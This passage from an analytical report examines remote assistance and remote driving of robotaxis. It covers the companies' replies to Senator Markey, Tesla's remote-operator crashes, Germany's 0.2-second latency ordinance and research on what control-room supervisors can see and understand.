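According to Waymo (2025), the audit lasted several months, included a visit of several days to observe operations, and confirmed that policies and practices followed the document. McNamara added that the auditors examined cybersecurity and checked whether the agents' work met the definition of assistance rather than driving. Such an audit can establish, more reliably than the company's word, that the training exists, that staff follow the procedures while the auditors watch, and that agents have no steering controls.

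The audit is much weaker evidence that the advice is good. Waymo's account of it contains no error rate, number of sessions examined or list of shortcomings. McNamara mentioned a visit to one of the company's four facilities but did not name it. The audit also measured Waymo against the industry's own document. Aurora says that it led the work on the definitions, and Markey (2026) complained that the document fails to identify the risks that remote assistance could introduce. The document treats assistance as not safety-critical, and a finding of full compliance does not test whether that premise is true. In January 2026, two months after Waymo announced the result, a car in Austin passed a stopped school bus on an agent's wrong advice. One error does not discredit an audit of procedures, but it shows that passing such an audit gives little assurance that any single answer is correct.

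The consortium has since added a second document, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), on how companies should train, qualify and assess assistants. It appeared on 25 August 2026, so the 2025 audit could not have covered it.

### How the other companies divide the work

Apart from Tesla, the companies limit their staff to assistance, but their letters to Markey describe different jobs.

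| Company | What starts a session | What the person may do | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | A trigger from the lorry | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Usually a proposal from the vehicle | Approve it or suggest something else | Michigan |
| Motional | The car stops and sends a plan | Approve it, suggest another path, direct the car to move or stop | Nevada |
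| Nuro | An uncertain or unusual situation | Give "limited, structured input" | United States |
| Waymo | A request from the car | Answer questions, request a lane, propose a path | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | A request, though staff also monitor the fleet | Assess the scene, suggest a path | United States |

May Mobility and Motional come closest to the German manoeuvre release, because the vehicle presents a plan and a person approves it. Waymo's agents more often answer a question about the scene. The answer can have the same effect as permission, since a car told that a lane is open may then drive into it. An agent who approves a plan knows what the car will do next, and Zoox's staff can see the car's planned actions. Waymo's two accounts list camera pictures and detected objects among the things an agent sees, but not the car's planned actions.

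Of the six companies, only Zoox said that its assistants monitor the fleet. It also tracks how busy they are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. May Mobility wrote of the rate at which its team "initiates" sessions, which leaves unclear whether an assistant can start one without being asked. Only Motional said that an agent may direct a car to move or stop at an emergency scene.

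Working conditions vary just as widely. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's shifts last seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. McNamara gave nine hours as a typical shift, and Waymo's agents can log out whenever they feel tired. None of the companies supplied error rates by hour of shift, so it is unclear from their letters whether the longer shifts lead to worse advice.

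### Senator Markey's questions and the missing rate

Markey put 14 questions to each of the seven companies on 3 February 2026. He asked about sites, licences, sobriety, delays, cybersecurity, training and the frequency of requests. He also asked for the number of vehicles per supervisor, copies of internal policies and a description of every crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part.

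Markey's letter compared remote assistants with aircraft dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground and are regulated. McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison because dispatchers monitor a flight throughout, whereas Waymo's agents answer single questions. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, likened their work to air traffic control instead. McNamara is right about the monitoring, but he does not answer Markey's other point, that aviation regulates people who influence a flight without touching the controls, while no federal standard does the same for remote assistants.

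Seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. McNamara called the figure a trade secret that competitors could use to judge Waymo's engineering progress, and said only that requests per mile had fallen materially. May Mobility argued that a comparison would mislead because companies count differently. Interiano wrote that Aurora's frequency "varies". Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality, and Tesla did not address the question in its reply.

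Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round such obstacles. We can't tell from these percentages whether the cars ask for help less often overall, because the total number of requests may have risen.

Markey's one figure from inside a control room came from an anonymous former Waymo operator, who told Reuters in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for 2020. Markey called the discrepancy unexplained, but the two figures may count different events, and the operator's is too old to describe the present system.

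The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey holds that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, makes a similar point about a Waymo help page, which states that a car "in autonomous mode" is responsible for its own driving. In his view, a car that has asked for help is not really in that mode. Under J3016, the car is still in autonomous mode because the ADS continues to perform the driving task. But Koopman's objection still has merit for the decision the car asked about, which it might have made differently without the answer.

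May Mobility's objection about comparability is reasonable, but the companies could answer it by publishing their definitions with their figures. Concern about secrecy is a reason to report to a regulator in confidence, and McNamara objected mainly to putting the data in a letter that might become public. The rate would be most useful for judging how many staff a fleet needs and how often its cars hold up traffic.

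The replies about crashes and near-misses matter more for safety but received less attention. Motional said remote assistance had never caused or contributed to a crash or near-miss. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, although both report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. Zoox pointed to its public crash reports, and Aurora repeated that its specialists do not operate the lorries. McNamara wrote five weeks after the Austin school-bus error and did not mention it.

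### Agents in the Philippines

At a Senate hearing the day after he sent his questions, Markey asked Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, where the agents worked. Peña confirmed that some were in the Philippines but had no figures, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). A spokesman then declined to give any. Two weeks later McNamara disclosed that about half of the agents were there, so the inquiry did bring out a figure that the company had withheld.

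NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* reported that Markey called the practice "completely unacceptable". He feared that agents abroad would see outdated pictures, and he objected to the loss of American jobs. McNamara replied that the route through the network affects the delay more than physical distance does. By Waymo's figures, the typical delay is still about a tenth of a second longer from the Philippines than from its American sites. That difference is small for a car waiting at some cones, since the exchange with an agent takes seconds. It would matter more if agents had to prevent collisions, which Waymo says they do not.

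The objection about licences is stronger. Markey's office found that Waymo was the only company with a substantial share of agents who hold no US licence. Motional had a few staff without one because a physical disability prevented them from getting it. McNamara answered that agents abroad hold a Philippine licence and learn the local American road rules. A general licence is only a rough test of the job, which is to interpret an unfamiliar street on a screen. Training in the local rules could be more useful than a US licence, if Waymo checks that the training works.

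The agent who made the error in the school-bus case was in Michigan, according to slides by Koopman (2026) that draw on federal investigators. The error is therefore not evidence against the staff in the Philippines, although the case at first seemed to support Markey, whose office asked whether the agent had held a US licence. The error also does not show that the staff in the Philippines are equally accurate. Waymo records whether its agents' answers are correct and could settle much of the dispute by publishing the error rate for each country.

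The case also raises a doubt about how Waymo divides the work. Waymo reserves the most complex tasks for its team in the United States, but a simple question can also have serious consequences. In Austin, the car asked only a yes-or-no question: whether it was facing a school bus with active signals.

Markey warned that hostile actors could seize a foreign site and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of cars. By McNamara's account, agents abroad have less control than that, since they respond to single requests and cannot steer. Waymo also encrypts the connection, requires hardware-based login and bans personal devices from the operations floor. An intruder could still do harm by giving false answers that the ADS failed to detect, or leave cars standing in the road by not answering.

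Markey has since urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is working on a bill, according to Blasting News' *Veicoli autonomi, Markey denuncia 'grave mancanza di trasparenza'* (2026). Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that California already has a law, signed on 30 September, that will regulate where remote drivers work and how they are licensed, starting in July 2028. Waymo maintains that it has no remote drivers, so the effect on its staff in the Philippines will depend on whether the law also covers people who only advise.

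## Remote driving: Tesla's last resort, Germany's ordinance and the effect of delay

Of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned, only Tesla lets its staff drive a car from a control room. In Tesla's reply of 26 March 2026, Karen Steakley, a director of public policy, described this as the final step when all other interventions have failed. Germany allows remote driving much more widely. Since December 2025, an ordinance has let companies run remotely driven vehicles on public roads at up to 80 km/h, provided that the delay stays below a fixed limit or the driver slows down.

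### What Tesla's operators may do

A session begins when the ADS or a passenger asks for help. Software assigns the request to an operator in Austin or Palo Alto, who cannot connect to a car at will. With a passenger, the operator talks over a two-way audio link. With the ADS, the operator may give advice or change the car's path, and can also send four kinds of command:

- nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed
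- lock or unlock the doors
- restart the car's systems
- change the destination or a point on the route.

If none of this works, the operator may take direct control for a short time, once the ADS grants access. The system then limits the car's acceleration and holds it to 10 mph (16 km/h). It also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts any command. Steakley said in one answer that the operator can take over at 2 mph or less, and in another that direct input starts only from a standstill. Under either condition, the operator does not take over in flowing traffic and has time to study the scene before moving off.

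Tesla's reason for allowing remote driving is that when a car has stopped somewhere awkward, driving it away remotely is quicker than waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee. This is a fair argument, because a company that only sends its cars advice has to send a person whenever the advice fails, and the car blocks the road until that person arrives.

Operators must have held a US driving licence for at least three years. They train in a classroom and behind the wheel, then work through simulated cases until a team lead approves them. Software monitors them for inattention during the shift.

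In her letter, Steakley did not answer Markey's questions about latency, crashes involving remote staff and internal policies, and she described some of the information he wanted as trade secrets. It is therefore unclear how poor a connection must be before the system refuses direct control, or what the car does if the link fails while an operator is driving. The missing information about link failure is less serious at the 10 mph limit than it would be on a faster road, because a car that braked immediately would stop in about two metres under moderate braking.

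### Three crashes with a remote operator

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report certain crashes to NHTSA under an order that the regulator issued in June 2021 and revised in April 2025. Wiacek (2026) used those reports in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* to count crashes in which the ADS had been engaged at some point in the preceding 30 seconds. Tesla withheld its crash descriptions as confidential business information for nearly a year. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, no other operator had redacted its reports completely.

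Tesla released the descriptions in May 2026. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, reproduces all 17. Most involve another road user hitting a Tesla, or a Tesla scraping something at low speed. In two of them a remote operator was driving:

- In July 2025, a car had stopped on the right-hand side of a street in Austin. The operator took control, turned left across the street, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
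- In January 2026, the safety monitor, Tesla's employee on board, asked for help with navigation. The operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight on and hit a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre.

Neither car had passengers. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the safety monitor in the first crash had minor injuries and did not go to hospital. The description that Alvarez reproduces mentions no injury. Both crashes happened before Steakley replied to Markey, who had asked for a description of every crash involving remote assistance.

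Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a third case, from May 2026. A car had stopped in a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. With a remote operator involved, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, causing minor damage and no injuries. Tesla's report was its first to list the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)".

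Electrek concludes that a person elsewhere was driving. This is the most natural reading, but Tesla's description allows another. Tesla calls the person a "remote assistance operator" and says the ADS was "being supported remotely". At 2 mph the car could have been moving under a series of nudge commands, which Tesla treats as less than direct control. The form does not settle the question either. IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers, has asked NHTSA to separate remote operation from remote assistance in the driver-type field and to define both carefully.

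IIHS also wants the reports to record the level of automation in use immediately before the impact, because the 30-second criterion does not show who was driving at that moment. The criterion might also exclude a crash from the reports if a remote operator had been driving for more than 30 seconds before the impact.

A crash rate cannot be calculated from these cases because Tesla does not publish how often its operators drive. The crash reports leave out remote interventions that ended safely, so Electrek's remark that every intervention in them ended in a collision does not show how often interventions fail. Still, Electrek's figure of three active cars in Houston suggests that there were few interventions there, and one of them ended in a collision about a month after the service began.

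The objects in all three cases were stationary. Delay may have contributed, but a car at 8 mph travels little more than a metre in a few tenths of a second, which hardly explains why someone drove across a street and over a kerb. A poor view or a wrong idea of the car's position is at least as plausible. The published descriptions include neither the latency nor what the operators could see on their screens. They show that a 10 mph limit does not prevent errors, though it reduces the damage they cause.

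### Where the delay comes from

Suppose a remote driver is steering a car past the unloading lorry when a van appears ahead. Seven things must happen before the car slows down:

1. The camera captures the van. At 30 frames a second, a change that occurs just after one frame waits up to 33 milliseconds (ms) for the next.
2. A computer in the car compresses the video, a step called encoding, because uncompressed video would overload a mobile connection.
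3. The network carries the data to the control room.
4. A computer in the control room decodes the video and the screen displays it.
5. The driver notices the van, decides to brake and presses the pedal.
6. The command travels back to the car.
7. The brakes respond and build up pressure.

Engineers call the time from the camera to the finished picture on the screen "glass-to-glass" latency (steps 1 to 4). Video usually accounts for most of the delay because it contains far more data than a command to brake. The figures Motional gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey fit this pattern, with 300 ms from the vehicle to the supervisor and 80 ms back. Motional does not let its staff drive cars remotely, but its figures can show how such a link would affect a remote driver.

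The two delays add up to 0.38 seconds. In that time, a car travels 1.7 metres at 10 mph and 5.1 metres at 30 mph. The driver's reaction time, which the table assumes is one second, adds to the delay.

| Speed | Distance in 0.2 s | Distance in 0.38 s | Distance during 1 s of reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.9 m |
| 10 mph | 0.9 m | 1.7 m | 4.5 m |
| 30 mph | 2.7 m | 5.1 m | 13.4 m |
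| 50 mph | 4.5 m | 8.5 m | 22.4 m |

Reaction time is the larger part in every row, but an on-board driver has that too, and remote driving adds the delay. Suppose a driver on board brakes just in time to stop at an obstacle, decelerating steadily at 5 metres per second squared. At 30 mph, a remote driver who reacts equally fast over the 0.38-second link starts braking 5.1 metres later and hits the obstacle at about 16 mph. At 10 mph, the remote driver starts braking 1.7 metres later, out of a braking distance of only 2 metres, and hits it at about 9 mph. The slower crash does far less harm, but the delay uses up nearly all the braking distance, so a remote driver at low speed in a tight space needs to leave a larger margin than feels natural.

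### Why a varying delay can be harder to handle

People can adapt to a constant delay. If the car always responds 0.3 seconds late, a driver learns to turn the wheel earlier and to wait for the result before correcting. When the delay keeps changing, the same movement produces a different result each time. A driver who sees no response may turn the wheel further, and both movements then take effect. The car swings too far, and the driver corrects in the opposite direction, but this correction is also delayed.

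May Mobility put the usual latency of its link from vehicle to control room at 100 to 140 ms and the worst case at 500 ms. At 30 mph, a car travels less than two metres during the usual delay and nearly seven metres during the worst. The remote driver may not notice that the picture is further out of date, because the video can look equally smooth in both cases.

Software can hold back pictures that arrive early so that they all appear with the same delay, but this makes the average delay longer. Whether a constant delay or a shorter average delay is better depends on the task. Following a winding lane requires constant small corrections and benefits from a predictable response, while stopping for a pedestrian requires the newest picture available.

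This reasoning is plausible, and research cited by the Law Commission supports it, but a regulator cannot use it to determine how much variation is acceptable. The best-known figure for delay is widely quoted but rests on limited evidence. Markey's office states that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and its only source is a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* The office compares this figure with the companies' one-way latencies without saying whether the 300 ms covers one direction or the whole loop from camera to car. If it covers the loop, a link with 150 ms in each direction already reaches it. One figure also cannot suit every speed, because in 300 ms a car travels 27 centimetres at 2 mph and 6.7 metres at 50 mph.

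### Germany's limit of 0.2 seconds

Germany has set a stricter figure that depends on speed. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's ordinance on remotely driven vehicles (StVFernLV) is dated 16 July 2025, came into force on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of 30 November 2030. Until the end of 2026, authorities may also permit remote driving through exemptions under older vehicle rules.

Glass-to-glass latency and command latency together may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the keeper takes extra measures. Under the ordinance, command latency runs from the output of the control in the driving station to the signal's arrival at the actuator in the car. The limit therefore excludes the driver's reaction time and the brakes' response time (steps 5 and 7 above).

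A slower link does not end the journey at once. The system must warn the driver and calculate a lower permitted speed, at which the car covers no more ground during the delay than it did before at 0.2 seconds:

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds

If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds at 50 km/h, the driver must slow to 40 km/h. With Motional's delay of 0.38 seconds, the driver would have to slow to about 26 km/h. The driver has to reach the new speed safely, taking traffic into account, so the system does not simply brake.

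The ordinance then requires a new calculation if the delay is still too long once the car has reached the adjusted speed. Read literally, this means that a constant delay of 0.25 seconds brings the speed down from 50 to 40, then to 32, then to about 26 km/h, and so on towards a standstill. The first reduction is already enough to keep the distance travelled during the delay constant. The further reductions may be meant to keep vehicles off persistently slow links, but the annex does not explain them. The annex also sets no limit on how much the delay may vary as long as it stays under 0.2 seconds.

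Tesla's speed limit also reduces how far a car travels during the delay. At 80 km/h, a car travels 4.4 metres during the longest delay Germany allows. At 10 mph, it would take almost a full second to travel that far. Tesla could therefore use a much worse link than a German company and its cars would still travel less far during the delay. But its operators often work in places where a metre matters, such as a blocked street or a construction site.

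### The driver and the driving station

The ordinance defines remote driving as the driving of a motor vehicle by a natural person outside it, using technical equipment. This person is legally the vehicle's driver for as long as they control it or are obliged to, so someone who walks away from the desk during a journey remains responsible. Because a remote driver is legally a driver, the presumption of fault that German law applies to drivers, but not to technical supervisors, should apply to them too. The vehicle's insurance must cover the remote driver's liability.

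Remote drivers must be at least 21, work for the vehicle's keeper and have held a licence of the matching class from the European Union, the European Economic Area or Switzerland for three uninterrupted years. They must meet the medical standards for drivers who carry passengers, and more than three penalty points disqualify them. The ordinance does not require an engineering degree, although the rules for technical supervisors do. This makes sense because the jobs need different skills, and a remote driver has to steer accurately by video. The required training covers the causes and effects of latency, how to compensate for it, picture errors and the nausea that screens can cause. The keeper must also check the driver's competence regularly, on the road or in a simulator.

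A remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time. Both the driver and the equipment must be in Germany, so a company could not base this work abroad, as Waymo has done with about half its assistants. Before each shift the driver takes a breath test for alcohol. During the drive, the station must check continuously that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves, the vehicle goes into a minimal risk condition, but if the driver only becomes inattentive, the station gives a warning first.

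The German rules on technical supervision require only that the data be good enough for a decision, but the ordinance on remote driving sets a minimum field of view. When a car or van drives straight ahead, the screens must show at least 210 degrees horizontally and 40 degrees vertically. The driver must also have views that replace the mirrors and a view for reversing. The picture must let the driver identify moving and stationary objects even in darkness and poor visibility. If the driver cannot see the edges of the vehicle clearly, the screen must mark them, which would help near a kerb or a barricade. The driver may use a headset instead of ordinary screens.

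The pedals and steering must let the remote driver feel brake pressure and steering resistance. The driver must be able to hear which direction sounds around the vehicle come from, the sound must arrive no later than the picture, and the driver may not switch it off. These requirements restore some of the cues a driver loses by not being in the car, but not the feel of acceleration or of ice.

### When the link fails

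The vehicle must detect for itself when it loses an essential connection or when a system needed for driving fails, and then bring itself to a minimal risk condition without endangering others. The remote driver and the passengers also have an emergency switch that triggers this stop. The keeper must make the data link redundant, for instance by using two mobile networks, so that one failure does not cut off the remote driver.

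One question in the British debate was whether a vehicle that can stop safely without its remote driver needs an ADS anyway. Germany requires some automation, but less than in an autonomous vehicle. For the stop, the vehicle may use functions below the level that the Road Traffic Act sets for automated driving. It must also have automatic emergency braking and, on motorways, lane-keeping assistance, and neither may be the same system that performs the stop.

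How well such limited automation copes depends on the place. Braking in lane on a straight road in light traffic is simple, but on a bend the vehicle still has to steer after losing the connection to its driver. The ordinance partly deals with this by requiring approval of the operating area. The keeper must submit a map of network coverage and bandwidth. The authority must examine places with poor reception, such as tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings, and test the vehicle's stop under real conditions in the area. A company can therefore avoid some dangerous places in advance, but a network may fail anywhere, and a wide outage would stop many vehicles at once.

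The driver may resume only after somebody has identified and removed the cause of the stop. The vehicle must record the quality of the link throughout every remote drive. For breakdowns, accidents and near-accidents, it stores data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after the event, and the keeper must send the data to the Federal Motor Transport Authority without delay. The listed events include a vehicle leaving its lane because of transmission delay.

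Keepers must also pay for independent research into how remote driving affects traffic and the remote drivers, and into whether the ordinance's requirements, including the 0.2-second limit, are appropriate. They must deliver interim reports every year and a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration. For a vehicle registered in the ordinance's first month, that would be the end of 2028, almost two years before the ordinance expires. This research could produce much better evidence than the American crash reports, because it would cover journeys without a crash.

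### Showing the driver the delay, or taking the driver out of the loop

One remedy is a predictive display, which uses the car's known speed and steering angle to estimate its current position and marks that position with an outline or a line on the delayed picture. The StVFernLV requires something similar. The driver must see the vehicle's lane and projected path, the measured delay, and a stopping distance made up of the distances covered during the delay, the driver's reaction and braking. The station may show the delay as an estimated position in the picture instead of a number in milliseconds, which is harder to use.

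A predictive display works well for the remotely driven car because its computer can use the commands the car has received, but it is much less reliable for other road users. If a child steps out from behind the lorry during the 0.3 seconds that the driver has not yet seen, the display cannot show the child because it is calculating from an older picture. Automatic emergency braking helps more in this case because the car detects the child and brakes without waiting for the network.

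Another remedy is to send the car a path instead of a stream of steering movements, much as a remote assistant does when proposing a way past the lorry. An onboard controller keeps the car on the path by correcting small deviations many times a second, without any network delay. If a command arrives late, the car starts late or follows an older path, but it does not weave. If the car also detects obstacles and may stop by itself, this is remote assistance rather than remote driving.

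Controlling the path in this way seems better than direct control when the car can still sense its surroundings and follow a line. Tesla's procedure reflects this, since operators must try advice and route changes before they take over. Path control fails when the onboard system cannot locate the car, or rejects every path because it mistakes a harmless object for an obstacle. Direct control can resolve such cases, but the onboard system then no longer corrects the operator's small errors. Electrek compares the Houston case with Waymo's 2 mph tool, but a tool with fixed steering angles would probably have helped little in a dead end.

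### The companies' figures and the limits of comparison

The latency figures below come from the companies' letters to Markey and from later correspondence with his office. All are the companies' own.

| Company | Typical latency, one-way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the supervisor, 80 ms back | Not published |
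| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

A ranking based on this table would be unreliable. Waymo defines latency as the time to transmit a piece of information between agent and car. The other published answers do not make clear whether they include delays from the camera, encoding and screen, and a company that counts these steps will look slower than one that counts only the network. Waymo's figures are also medians, so half of its transmissions take longer than 150 or 250 ms, and the company does not say how much longer.

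The most important missing figure is Tesla's, because Tesla is the only company in the table whose staff may drive the vehicles remotely. Interiano gave no figure for Aurora either, but Aurora's lorries are meant to stop safely if nobody answers. Tesla cannot make that argument for the time when an operator is steering.

Markey's office accepts that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance, but suggests that the longest delays at May Mobility and Zoox may be too long for useful advice in a dangerous situation. The companies reply that their supervisors do not have to prevent collisions. McNamara wrote that Waymo has never used remote driving because it is "far more sensitive to latency" than assistance. Zoox's lawyer, Christopher Nalevanko, added that a robotaxi would not follow guidance based on an outdated picture if that guidance conflicted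 with reality.

The companies are right that a threshold for remote driving does not carry over to remote assistance. A remote driver corrects the car continuously, and each correction depends on seeing the result of the last, so delay affects the whole drive. A remote assistant gives one answer, while the ADS keeps steering and braking with current information. If the assistant takes five seconds to understand a scene, another 100 ms of delay makes the answer about two per cent older. Shortening cars' wait for a free assistant would usually help more than a faster network.

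Old information can still lead to bad advice, though. An assistant may correctly report that a lane is open, and a worker may close it before the car sets off. The age of the answer hardly matters if the ADS detects the change, but a car that requested help because it could not interpret the scene may not detect that the answer is now wrong. A sensible limit for assistance would therefore restrict how old the images behind an answer can be when the car acts on it. May Mobility has a safeguard of this kind that blocks expired commands, but the company did not tell Markey how many seconds pass before a command expires.

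Cars pull over when the connection is poor, and Markey's office also sees this as an admission that they depend on remote help. It shows that they may need help to complete a trip, which the companies do not deny, but not that they need it to avoid a crash. The office makes a stronger point when it says that pulling over relies on the car finding a safe place to stop without advice.

Of all forms of remote assistance, ordering a moving car to stop comes closest to remote driving in its sensitivity to delay. The supervisor has seen a danger that the car has missed, so the car's own check offers no protection, and at 30 mph the car travels another 1.3 metres for each tenth of a second of delay. A company that relies on its staff to give such orders needs a latency limit much like the one for remote drivers, even if those staff never steer.

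## What an operator has to see: control-room experiments and the Cruise collision

A fast link delivers a recent picture, but a remote supervisor still has to understand what it shows. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness. The most widely used definition, by Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the things in the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) keeps these levels but argues that the definition assumes someone who is at the scene and has been following events.

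At the first level, a supervisor looking at the stopped lorry sees hazard lights, a solid line and an oncoming van. At the second, the supervisor concludes that the lorry is unloading and will stay where it is. At the third, the supervisor estimates whether the van will arrive before the car is back in its lane. The supervisor needs only the first two levels to say whether the lorry is parked, but needs all three to release a manoeuvre.

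The second level is often why the vehicle needs a person. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a crowd blocking the road. A human driver might edge forward through people who are just in the way, but not if they had gathered round a casualty. An ADS may detect every pedestrian correctly in both cases and still miss the difference.

### Joining a scene cold

A driver builds up awareness continuously. A driver who has followed a lorry down the street knows that a cyclist rode past on its far side and has not reappeared, but a supervisor who first sees the scene when the vehicle requests help sees only the lorry. Mutzenich and colleagues describe the supervisor as "dropping in" and having to build awareness from nothing. Waymo's agents can rewind the video, but this takes time and works best if they already suspect that something happened.

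Depth is hard to judge on a screen, partly because a forward camera weakens a cue that drivers use. As drivers move, near objects shift across their field of view faster than distant ones. Any sound from the street competes with the noise of the control room. But a remote supervisor can also have information that a driver lacks, because the car's sensors can cover directions in which a driver is not looking, and other cars in the fleet may have reported the same obstruction.

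### How long it takes to understand a scene

Mutzenich and colleagues collected timings from earlier experiments, most of them on ordinary or partly automated driving.

| Situation | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Driver takes back control of a partly automated car on the road | About 3 s |
| Driver takes back control after playing on a tablet | 5–8 s |
| Driver becomes aware of a hidden or developing hazard | About 8 s |
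| Driver in a simulation feels safe enough to take over | About 12 s |
| Viewer of a video can reproduce the traffic layout on a three-lane road | 7–20 s |
| Viewer of a video can judge the relative speeds of other cars | 20 s or more |
| Remote operator understands why a vehicle is stuck, if the vehicle specifies the problem | About 29 s |
| The same, if the vehicle does not specify it | About 162 s |

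None of these experiments involved a robotaxi and a professional remote assistant. The drivers who took back control were sitting in the car, so they already had some sense of the road. Reproducing a whole traffic layout is harder than answering most questions a remote assistant would get from a car. The last two figures come from field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on varied terrain, where a plan might fail because the ground was too bumpy.

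Waymo's claim that its agents answer within seconds on average is still plausible for narrow questions, since an agent can tell whether a lorry is parked without knowing the position of every surrounding car. The same speed would be worrying when an agent clears a car to enter an oncoming lane, because viewers took longest to judge relative speed. The car's sensors measure an oncoming van's speed directly, so a display could show when the van will arrive and leave the supervisor to judge what the display does not show, such as whether the van is about to turn off.

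The gap between 29 and 162 seconds is a good argument for sending a reason with every request. But the reason is the ADS's own diagnosis, and if it is wrong, it directs the supervisor's attention to the wrong part of the scene. A supervisor who doesn't know what happened in the last minute has little information to check it against.

### What researchers have tried in control rooms

In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) studied what people take from a video of a road. They showed ten participants eight driving videos from motorways, rural roads, residential streets and A roads (British main roads). When each video stopped, the participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. Fixed questions can alert viewers to things they had missed, which open descriptions avoid. With ten participants, the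 study is better suited to listing what people notice than to measuring how often they miss something important.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has been designing a workplace for remote operators of automated vehicles. *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport* presents an early version, an interface for someone who observes an automated shuttle and takes control when its automation cannot cope, and reports a usability evaluation by experts. In *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024) focused on the German technical supervisor. They used an initial evaluation of their interface to design a prototype workplace, and then tested it.

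DLR has also worked on what appears on the screens. *Evaluation of a User Interface Displaying Augmented Video Streams*, by Schrank, Wilbrink and Oehl, examined camera pictures with added graphics as an aid for remote assistants. *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, a dissertation Schrank (2026) completed in July, suggests that contingency plans could guide a system that adapts its help to the context or the operator's state. This could spare a supervisor who joins without knowing the situation from searching through nine camera views. However, such a system may bring up the relevant view only for problems its designers foresaw.

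Other groups have concentrated on how the supervisor replies. Nick and Deml (2025), in *The Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles*, propose a workplace for high-level assistance with problems such as roadworks and ambiguous perceptions. *Guiding, Not Driving* (2025) presents a command-based interface and a usability study of it. A poster from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles*, notes that drawing a path gives the operator more freedom and suits unusual situations better. Drawing a path also requires more understanding, because the supervisor has to judge the width of the gap beside the lorry, whereas choosing "go round on the left" from a menu leaves that measurement to the car.

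Usability tests help find confusing controls before a real vehicle depends on them, but they do not show how well people understand a scene. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* names workload, complacency and overtrust of automation as other influences on how people perform with unmanned vehicles. A supervisor can find a display pleasant and quick to use and still approve the car's proposals too readily. To detect that, an experiment would have to include requests in which the car is wrong and count how many of them the participants approve.

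The same concern applies to the choice between camera video and a reconstructed scene, which is a drawing of the objects the ADS has detected. A drawing is easier to read than dark or rainy video, and it can show the scene from above. But it leaves out whatever the ADS has missed, which may be what the supervisor most needs to see. Overlaying the detected objects on live video seems better, because the supervisor can then see when a cyclist has no box around them and so hasn't been detected.

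### What the display must show for each task

The timings and the limits of each kind of picture suggest that a supervisor needs different information for different tasks.

| Task | What the supervisor must know | What the display must show |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | What the object or scene is | The object in a sharp camera picture, the reason for the request, and a recording of the preceding seconds |
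| Release a manoeuvre | Whether the path is clear and will stay clear | The planned path on live video, everything that could enter it, arrival times of approaching traffic, and areas hidden from the cameras |
| Order a stop | That the car is heading for something it has not recognised | Live video in the direction of travel, the age of the picture, the objects detected, and where the car would come to rest |
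| Restart after a stop | Why the car stopped, and where everyone near it is now | A recording from before the stop, the ADS's diagnosis, views close to the body and wheels, and sound |

Image quality matters most when the supervisor has to answer a question about an object. Field of view matters most for a release, because a narrow picture of the lorry may exclude the van. A reconstructed scene alone is almost useless for a stop order, because the supervisor intervenes when the ADS has not recognised the danger. Before a restart, the supervisor needs the history as well, because somebody who was beside the car ten seconds ago and is no longer visible may have walked away or may be underneath it.

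### The collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023

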